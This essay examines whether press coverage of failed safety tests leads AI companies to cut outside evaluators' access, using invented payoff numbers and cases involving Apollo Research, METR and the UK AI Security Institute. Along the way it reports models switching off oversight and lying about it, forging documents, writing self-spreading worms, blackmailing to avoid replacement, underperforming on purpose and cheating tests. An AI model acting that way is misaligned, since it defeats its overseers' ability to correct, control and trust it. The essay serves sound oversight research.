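# Whether publicity about failed safety tests discourages AI companies from giving evaluators access

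## What outside evaluators are given and why publicity might cost them it

Before AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some companies also let outside evaluators, which may be nonprofits, firms or government institutes, run tests. Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model, or to see evidence about it, before the public can use it. Companies grant this access largely by choice. Evaluators then publish at least some of what they find, and journalists write about it. Some people who study AI oversight worry that bad headlines will lead companies to give evaluators less access. Publicity could also have the opposite effect, since a company that shuts evaluators out may look as if it has something to hide.

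### The evaluators and what they get

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. METR says it takes no funding from the leading labs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but a company can withdraw free access too. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) similarly count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

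Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or hide what they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, for autonomous behaviour, and for weak safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among specialist groups, SecureBio works on biological risks, Irregular works on security, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break the safeguards that companies build around their models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that the field probably has only a few hundred dedicated full-time employees.

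*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what these groups receive into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access to the model, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have produced. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Results also depend on which version is tested, because a model ready for release refuses many dangerous requests, and a test of that version can miss what the model is able to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, asked for a "helpful only" version alongside the one the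 public would get. It also asked for a way to switch safeguards off, the ability to fine-tune (train the model further on chosen examples), and regular technical talks with the company's own testers.

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. They help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received them, and that the pilots that did share them tended to provide fixed examples instead of the trace for every query.

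Evaluators can learn more from a company's internal documents than from its model. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment assessments, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers at the time. Access can also vary between reviews of the same report. METR's evaluators saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who also worked for METR, had only the internal report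 for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which came out sixteen days earlier.

Time is often the most limited of the three. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the institute's own plan, the lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. Less than a week is therefore too short to run even the lightest tier and check the results before release.

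Historically, evaluators saw a finished model shortly before its launch. Several now want access earlier, according to interviews by the news site TechCrunch that are reported in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026). Adam Gleave of FAR.AI would compare checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, to find when a worrying behaviour began. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wants to check whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training, which outsiders can currently learn only from the company.

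### Why companies can mostly say no

Brundage and colleagues found that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and hold most of the leverage over the terms, which are set in contracts that the public and regulators rarely see. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making outside evaluation a duty. Signatories must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators, and in return the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

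Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. Shortly before the Accord, Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill". SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) is more critical, arguing that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

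Companies still have reasons to give evaluators access. One is that testing is useful. Evaluators at the UK and US institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues add several commercial reasons: trust among business and government customers, an advantage in procurement, possible evidence in court, and the data an insurer needs to write a policy. Anthropic also says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share their conclusions. That arrangement is useful only if people believe the evaluator would have reported a problem.

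### From a bad result to a closed door

The claim that publicity discourages access assumes a sequence of events. An evaluator publishes an adverse finding, meaning a result that reflects badly on the model or on the company's safety practices. Journalists cover it, and the company loses something, perhaps customers or goodwill with regulators. Next time, the company gives evaluators less access. This fall in access, or in its depth, is called a chilling effect. A company may also reduce access without having had bad coverage itself, because it has seen a rival get bad coverage and expects the same.

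Brundage and colleagues warn in an appendix that media backlash to reports of safety incidents could push developers to obscure safety information or evaluators to soften their conclusions. Several of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they have firsthand knowledge of this pressure and a stake in relieving it. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks a company takes when it gives evaluators deeper access to a model, since an evaluator with better tools may find worse behaviour. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry, describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. All three groups argue from incentives, which makes it plausible that publicity reduces access but doesn't establish how often it does.

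Several things have to happen before a failed test makes a company less willing to give evaluators access, and any of them may not. The contract may let the company stop or redact the report. Journalists may not be interested in a technical finding. Coverage may do no harm, and a story about a frighteningly capable model might even help advertise it. (Some evaluation practices grew out of efforts to market new models, Curi notes.) Finally, the company has to conclude that it would have done better without the evaluator, which is doubtful if the fault would have come out anyway once millions of people used the model.

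METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Within two weeks, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described concern in the field about the findings, along with calls for new regulation. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or to avoid bad publicity.

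A company can reduce an evaluator's access in several ways, of which outright refusal is the most visible. An evaluator who is refused can still test the public version, but with the safeguards on and under the limits that apply to customers. A company may instead grant access too late for the results to affect the release, or withhold the helpful-only version or the reasoning traces. Such delays and restrictions may result from neglect as much as from a decision. Brundage and colleagues list severe query limits and models that change mid-test among the routine problems of evaluation.

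The company may also leave access unchanged but take more control over publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions. The company may instead choose a friendlier evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Such shopping gets easier as more evaluators become available, and by autumn 2026 the consultancy Accenture was evaluating for Anthropic alongside METR and SecureBio. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose Accenture for leniency, but a company with several evaluators can stop using one and still appear committed to evaluation.

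### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model helps to show what publicity and secrecy each do to the bargain. Every number in it is made up.

A company is deciding whether to admit an evaluator. Testing produces an adverse finding with probability q = 0.4. If it does, the evaluator publishes the finding with probability s, and publication reduces the company's payoff by 10. Testing has a direct benefit of 2, because the company learns of faults it can repair. A fully credible clean record is worth 3. If the company refuses access, its payoff is 0.

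Suppose the tests end and nothing adverse appears. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator found no fault or found one and kept it private. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance of a fault is

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

The numerator is the chance of a fault that stayed private, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no fault. If the evaluator always publishes (s = 1), the result is 0, so silence means there was no fault. If it publishes half the time, the result is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If it never publishes, the result is 0.4, the same as the probability of a fault before the tests.

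A clean record should be worth more the further it lowers suspicion, so the model multiplies the record's full value of 3 by the fraction by which suspicion falls. With s = 1, suspicion falls to zero and the record keeps its full value. With s = 0.5, suspicion falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a drop of three-eighths, so the record is worth 1.125. With s = 0, the record is worth nothing. The company's expected payoff is the direct benefit, minus the expected loss from publication, plus the value of a clean record times the chance of getting one. For s = 0.5, that is 2 − 2 + (0.8 × 1.125) = 0.9.

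| Probability of publication (s) | Chance of a fault after silence | Value of a clean record | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

The company's payoff from letting the evaluator in is 2 − 2.2s, where s is the probability of publication, so it would accept any probability up to about 0.91. If publication is certain, the payoff is −0.2 and the company narrowly refuses access. Under complete secrecy the payoff rises to 2 and the company readily grants access, but the public learns nothing because it would hear nothing whatever the tests found.

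I would not draw conclusions from the refusal, because a loss of 9 instead of 10 would turn the −0.2 into a gain, and nobody has measured the real loss. The point about silence is more reliable, because a clean record under complete secrecy is worthless whatever the other numbers are.

A company may also lose something by denying access, such as trust, customers, insurance or legal standing. If that loss is set at 1, refusing yields −1 while access under full publication still yields −0.2, so the company lets the evaluator in. In this example, any loss above 0.2 would be enough. Access can therefore be secured either by suppressing some findings or by making companies lose more when they refuse. Each suppressed finding makes a clean result less informative, until under complete secrecy outsiders learn nothing from it. If companies lose enough by refusing, the evaluator can publish everything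 and a clean result stays fully informative.

### Refusal as bad news

Economists have an argument that a company that refuses should suffer for it even if nobody sets out to punish it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they wish. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their proof. Buyers would then assume that silent sellers had a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the sellers with a 3 would disclose too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the sellers with a 2 would also disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling,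 ends with only the worst sellers staying silent and buyers knowing it.

The payoff model follows the same logic. A company that puts its chance of an adverse finding at 0.2, half the figure above, expects a payoff of 2.4 under full publication and would welcome the evaluator. If confident companies accept evaluation, those that refuse are disproportionately the ones with reason to fear the findings, and customers and journalists should think less of them for refusing. On this view, bad publicity need not reduce access, because a company that ends access after a critical report only confirms the criticism.

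The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has proof and chose not to show it. With AI models they often don't know this, because an evaluator may never have asked for access or may have lacked the staff to test the model. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports companies publish with their models sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, and that Google DeepMind frequently does this. A refusal does a company no harm if nobody sees it, so evaluators care about disclosure of conditions, the right to say publicly what access a company refused them and what it redacted (Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency"). AI companies also differ from Grossman's sellers, who already know the quality of their goods. A company that admits an evaluator may learn something new about its own model at the same time as the evaluator does.

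Unravelling also depends on a suspicious audience. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are suspicious of silence. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A guesser then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. Full unravelling did not happen. Senders reported high numbers and tended to hold back low ones, and guessers who heard nothing guessed too high on average. Senders' expectations about how guessers would react to silence were accurate on average, so withholding was a reasonable choice. Guessers became more sceptical when the experimenters repeatedly told them the true numbers.

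The experiment points to a weakness in the optimistic theory, although professional buyers, such as a bank choosing an AI supplier, may be harder to fool than students guessing numbers. If outsiders in the payoff model drew no bad inference from silence, the company would receive the full 3 for a clean record even under complete secrecy, and its payoff there would rise from 2 to 5. Feedback corrected the students' mistake, but it is scarce here because the public seldom learns what a test that never took place would have found.

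### What would count as evidence

Theory therefore doesn't settle whether bad coverage reduces or increases access, so the answer depends on what companies do afterward. The basic test compares a company's access before and after the coverage with access over the same period at companies that had none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that evaluators' time with new models falls from 20 days to 10 at the company in the news and from 20 to 14 elsewhere. Six of the ten lost days probably reflect something that affected the whole industry, such as faster release schedules, so only the other four might be a chilling effect. The same comparison is needed for the type of model access and for the documents, because a company can cut one while holding another steady.

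Other causes could still explain the remaining gap. A more capable model gives a company better reasons to fear leaks. The staff who work with evaluators may have left, or the evaluator may have decided to spend its time elsewhere. Bad publicity can also prompt a company to offer more access. In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, according to NPR, researchers judged the actual programme much narrower than the promise. Whether that counts as a rise or a fall depends on whether it is compared with the access evaluators had before September or the access Altman offered.

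Two distortions would hide a chilling effect even from a careful comparison. If one company's bad press leads its rivals to restrict access too, access also falls in the comparison group. And if evaluators soften their reports to keep their access, access will appear unaffected, so researchers need to track the wording of reports as closely as the terms of access. The most persuasive evidence would be a company withdrawing only the kind of access that led to the damaging story, or internal records in which its staff give the coverage as their reason for restricting access.

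## Apollo Research and METR after widely reported findings

News outlets have reported damaging findings from Apollo Research about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company then had to decide whether to let Apollo test its next model. METR's history with the two companies goes back further and includes a gap of more than a year that began soon after METR first made headlines. These records allow a rough before-and-after comparison, though neither has a clean control group.

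### OpenAI after the o1 headlines

On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the system card, the safety report published with a model, OpenAI (2024) reported that Apollo had found o1 capable of a basic form of scheming, Apollo's term for an AI covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or users. When told to pursue a goal strongly, the model tried to switch off what it took to be its oversight in 5% of cases and subtly altered data to suit its own goal in 19%. When Apollo asked about such actions afterwards, the model denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. Apollo thought catastrophe unlikely because o1 was not capable enough when acting on its own, but it had not designed the tests to measure that risk.

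The headlines were blunter. NDTV's *Can AI Deceive You?* (2024) reported that o1 had "just got caught for it". A week after the release, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) listed stories in TIME, The Times, TechCrunch and The Information near the top of its achievements. The update also reported wider partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones beginning with Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the six months it covered came before the headlines, so the partnerships provide little evidence of how companies reacted to the coverage. Apollo was earning money from contracts with AI companies while asking philanthropists for recurring seven-figure commitments, so press coverage probably helped it with donors even if it might worry the companies.

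In its next decision about access, twelve weeks later, OpenAI let Apollo test GPT-4.5. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists nine OpenAI assessments after o1, the last of them in July 2026. Apollo also gained more access to the models it tested. It had not seen o1's reasoning traces and had relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to give. By August 2025, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo could analyse GPT-5's reasoning traces and test a helpful-only version. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 2.5% of runs, half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but the helpful-only version did so in 28%.

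A company that wanted to avoid another o1 story would have had good reason to withhold both reasoning traces, which can show a model planning to deceive and are more quotable than its final answer, and models without safety training, which usually behave worse. OpenAI gave Apollo more of the kind of access that had led to the bad coverage, the opposite of what we would expect if publicity discouraged access. The headlines didn't necessarily cause the improvement. OpenAI may simply have found Apollo useful, since the two organisations were also doing research together and in September 2025 published a study of a training method meant to reduce scheming.

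GPT-5.6 Sol drew more unflattering coverage in July 2026. Apollo found that the model remarked far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported OpenAI's caution that this might be a bad sign, since the model could have noticed without saying so. Four months later, OpenAI brought a team of six from Apollo into the company for a pilot, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced. By December, however, the two disagreed about how much of the promised access Apollo was getting.

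### Anthropic after the advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo issued its harshest published verdict on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had contracted it to test. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself, or tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo doubted that these attempts would have worked and did not think the snapshot's scheming could cause catastrophic harm. But the snapshot schemed and deceived often enough that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic quoted that advice in the system card it released on 22 May 2025.

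Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour on a fault in the snapshot, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025, Fortune) reports that the company largely fixed this by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Anthropic then released the repaired model without Apollo's test results for the final version. It concluded from similar tests of its own that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

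The missing retest is a real gap in Apollo's access, but press coverage can't have caused it, because no story had yet appeared. Fear of coverage is also a poor explanation. Anthropic had already decided to publish the first round of results, and if it was right about the repair, a second round would have given reporters better results to report. Lack of time seems more likely, although Anthropic gave no reason in the card.

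Reporters covered the advice the next day. In Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Anthropic executives acknowledged the behaviour, said it deserved further study and insisted that the released model was safe. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety efforts, treated the findings as a reason for more testing, saying "this work is very needed".

Apollo tested another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four months later. Its findings were again unwelcome, with evidence that the snapshot deliberately underperformed on some tests and often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo had less than a week for this work. The release schedule explains the short window better than resentment over Apollo's findings in May, because the UK AI Security Institute, which had not advised against releasing Opus 4, was just as rushed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing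 Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects dates published by companies and evaluators, quotes Anthropic's description of the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

Apollo's later record with Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 after the UK institute had tested it for eight days and its American counterpart for about a week, but Apollo lists no assessment of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and a second two days later, though it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The model recognised tests so often that ordinary results would have meant little, and Apollo expected that the further experiments it needed would take significant time. Apollo lists no Anthropic model after Opus 4.6. By July, Apollo had assessed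 three more OpenAI models and Meta's Muse Spark.

Of everything in the two records, this silence looks most like a chilling effect. But Anthropic went back to Apollo twice after the bad coverage, and a company angry about May 2025 would probably not have waited until 2026 to act on it. During the same period, Anthropic was giving METR unpublished evidence for reviews of its risk reports. Apollo may also have lost interest, which outsiders could not distinguish from Anthropic deciding not to invite it back. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators needed white-box access to deal with models that can tell when they are being tested, and that without it they might soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control. An evaluator who believes that has little reason to accept another few days with a finished model.

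| Apollo's finding | Coverage | Next listed access at the same company | Depth of that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024: o1 capable of basic scheming | TIME, The Times, TechCrunch, The Information, NDTV | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Six evaluations of scheming; reasoning traces and a helpful-only version by August 2025 |
| 22 May 2025: advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | Axios, Fortune | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | One snapshot, for less than a week |
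| 9 July 2026: no sign of substantially higher scheming risk in GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer remarks about being tested | Transformer | Pilot inside OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people for four months, with the scope in dispute |

### The blackmail story and what Anthropic published afterwards

Axios and Fortune both led their Opus 4 coverage with blackmail, a result from Anthropic's own staff, rather than with Apollo's advice. In a fictional scenario, Opus 4 often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to stop the company from replacing it. It did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model no choice except blackmail or accepting replacement, and wrote in the system card that the model strongly preferred ethical means when it had any.

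Denying Apollo access would therefore have done little to reduce Anthropic's bad press. To avoid the headlines, the company would also have had to stop publishing its own results, which would have been easier to suppress because no outsider knew of them.

Some people who followed the coverage thought it rewarded the wrong companies. Anthropic had released a 120-page system card, nearly three times the length of its previous one (Willison, 2025), while Google and OpenAI had recently published safety reports late or not at all. Reporters criticised them for that, Nolan wrote, but a missing report is less newsworthy than a model that resorts to blackmail. The difference in coverage also did not reflect a difference in the models, because in tests Anthropic published in June 2025, rival companies' models resorted to blackmail too.

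Anthropic's later reports did not narrow in scope, as they should have if this treatment discouraged openness. Anthropic had called the alignment assessment in the Opus 4 card, which contained the blackmail result, a first-time pilot, but such assessments then became routine. The Claude Opus 4.5 card covers sabotage, sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and the Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026) adds reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Anthropic also began writing separate reports on the risk of sabotage. The first (Anthropic, 2025) has an appendix on an Apollo evaluation, and a later *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Opus 4.6.

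However, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in late 2025 that Anthropic had supplied its own summary of the outside evaluators' key findings for Sonnet 4.5. Four months before that release, Anthropic had printed Apollo's bullet points verbatim, including the advice not to deploy. The change may only reflect the rush before launch, but paraphrasing gives a company more room to soften a result than quoting does. Covering a wide range of topics doesn't rule out selective reporting either, since Anthropic could assess sabotage in every system card and still leave out the one result that would have made the news.

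### METR's missing year

METR first received publicity for testing early versions of GPT-4, which it did as part of the Alignment Research Center before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI published an example from those tests in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have trouble with its eyesight. The story of an AI lying to a human to get help was widely reported.

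OpenAI had chosen to publish the finding. METR later explained that it did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It asked people not to say that it had audited either model. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations, without the access that a proper evaluation needs, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the version OpenAI released.

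METR also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and then appears to have had no special access for about a year. According to a 2024 survey of the companies' public statements, they were barely using outside evaluators. The survey identified one recent case of a company sharing a model with such a group before release, Google DeepMind's with the UK institute, and described that access as minimal. This assessment was slightly too harsh, since Google had also let unnamed outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks with the option of turning its safety filters off.

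The gap in METR's access followed the TaskRabbit headlines, but the headlines may not have caused it. They were about OpenAI, and METR seems to have lost access to Anthropic's new models as well. Anthropic might have been alarmed by a rival's bad press, but the explanation it gave was that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its own staff. Someone involved in the work recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models, which made it hard to keep one running for outsiders, and that the contacts on both sides kept changing because both organisations were growing fast. The same person thought that sharing a model was easy once everything was set up, provided the company trusted the evaluator not to leak information or damage its reputation without good cause. So reputation did matter as part of the general trust that access required,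 but not necessarily because of any one story.

Part of the missing year may also have been METR's own choice. It said in the 2024 statement that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation, and that it could do this without becoming an auditor. Whether it would take on more testing depended on how well it could hire and what governments wanted, as well as on the companies' interest.

OpenAI gave METR access to o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and to o1-preview six days later. Testing was to end on 9 September. In December, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of the full o1 without knowing which tool formats the model had been trained on, and it judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious. Apollo's o1 findings made headlines the same month. The dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* show that testing periods mostly got longer in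 2025. If bad press had led OpenAI to restrict access in 2023, it should have done so again in 2025.

| Release | Model | METR's testing time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini and o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 days and 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About a week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | About three weeks; OpenAI gave the figure as 15 days |
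| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Three weeks |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Two weeks |

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the model's release, which roughly matches the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most tests. As testing periods grew longer, METR also received better material, and by June 2026 it had both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, along with the raw reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims.

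Evaluators had less time again in 2026, whether or not they had upset a company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers had days where they once had weeks, and shared one rate-limited connection to a model with other groups. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 that April, and the UK institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies were hurrying to release models, which left everyone less time to test them. If companies had been reacting to bad publicity, evaluators who had published damaging findings would have lost more time than the others.

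A comparison between companies gives some support to the publicity explanation. The Future of Life Institute recorded the longest uninterrupted access each company had given an evaluator before a release, as of late 2025. xAI had given more than five weeks, Google DeepMind three to five weeks, and OpenAI two to three weeks, for GPT-5. OpenAI named nine outside groups that had tested its model, while xAI and Google DeepMind named none. Anonymous evaluators therefore seem to have had the most time, as one would expect if companies give more time when findings are less likely to become public. Three companies are too few to establish this, and much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers. Longer access also isn't necessarily better access, since Google DeepMind's evaluators had only black-box access with the filters off, while some of OpenAI's had a helpful-only version.

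### Whether the evaluators held back

Continued access would mean little if Apollo and METR had kept it by softening or withholding their findings. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that they hadn't. Apollo gave it more than five months after the o1 coverage, when it knew how the press could use such a statement, and the advice went further than anything Apollo had reported about OpenAI's models. Anthropic also confirmed that the results largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot of the model, so in this case Anthropic could check whether Apollo had played anything down.

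Apollo's later verdicts are milder. These are the main findings it lists for each assessment after o1, in brief.

| Date | Model | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Lower scheming risk than o1 |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Lower scores than o1, but some sabotage and deliberate underperformance |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early snapshot | More strategic deception than in any model studied before |
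| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Deceptive in some scenarios; often reasons about the purpose of tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deliberate underperformance; strong awareness of being tested |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Sometimes falsifies data or denies its actions; catastrophe through scheming unlikely |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Comparable to other recent models |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
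| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Low rates of covert deception and sabotage |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No evidence of substantially elevated risk compared with earlier models |
| May 2026 | Muse Spark | Highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had observed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models compared |

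Since late 2025, most of Apollo's entries on OpenAI models have amounted to a statement that the new model is no worse than the last. An evaluator might write that way to keep a client happy, or because the models had improved. Apollo reported in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, but it wasn't sure this was good news, because the models might only be getting better at doing what they believe their graders reward. Whatever the motive for the wording, a reader who sees only the latest comparison can't tell how deceptive the new model is, since its predecessor may already have been deceptive. Still, the entries for GPT-5.3-Codex and Muse Spark are hardly flattering, and Muse Spark was the first Meta model on Apollo's list.

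Apollo has revised one result in a company's favour. After OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for one of its tests, and the model's deception rate on that test fell from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo announced the change itself, giving both figures and the reason, and warned in the same post that GPT-5 might behave better in tests than in use. This openness suggests that Apollo was not quietly softening its findings to please OpenAI.

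METR's recent work has been subject to more direct control. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The approved post still reported that METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR dealt with the model's cheating, and Transformer turned that into a headline. OpenAI's review evidently let some embarrassing results through, even though the communications team's job includes protecting the company's image. Readers can't know whether the review removed others, or whether METR left something out of the draft because it knew OpenAI would read it.

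Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, came close to describing that pressure in the July 2026 Axios article. Because companies share their private models voluntarily, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought short testing windows and limited connections resulted from the same dependence. Chan no longer has access to protect, so these comments are good evidence that evaluators feel pressure. Chan did not say that METR changed a finding, and no documented case has emerged of either group doing so to keep its access.

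Fear of a lawsuit can also lead evaluators to narrow their testing or soften their conclusions, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends protecting them from liability for agreed tests and for reporting the results through agreed channels. Narrower testing is harder to detect than softened conclusions, because the published report can be candid about the tests that were run even if they avoided sensitive questions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) raises a similar concern that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to serve mainly the companies' purposes.

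The clearest evidence that researchers withhold findings concerns those who test AI systems without an invitation. Many people who discover flaws in general-purpose AI systems never report them, according to a paper described by the Knight First Amendment Institute, partly because they lack legal protection and a proper reporting channel. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that the major developers' policies often discouraged outside evaluation and that few companies welcomed it, for fear of exposing flaws in their products. Apollo and METR have contracts that permit their testing, but unlike uninvited researchers, they have an ongoing relationship with the developers to lose.

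Published findings can't show how much Apollo or METR left out. Apollo lists only assessments that companies included in their system cards, so its list would omit any request that a company refused and any test whose results stayed private. Claude Opus 4.5 is missing from the list, which could be because Anthropic turned Apollo away, because Apollo was too busy, or because Apollo tested the model and agreed not to publish. The record is weakest for METR's earliest work. METR had no right to disclose what it found in GPT-4 or Claude, so readers can't infer anything about the models from the lack of further bad news from those tests. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem across the field, where outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

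## The UK AI Security Institute after its incident report of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that one of Anthropic's models had targeted real people during a test. Four weeks later Anthropic released that model's successor without letting the institute test it first. Judging by the dates alone, this looks more like a chilling effect than anything in Apollo's or METR's history. But the US government had been restricting who could use Anthropic's strongest models since before the incident.

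### The tests that went out of bounds

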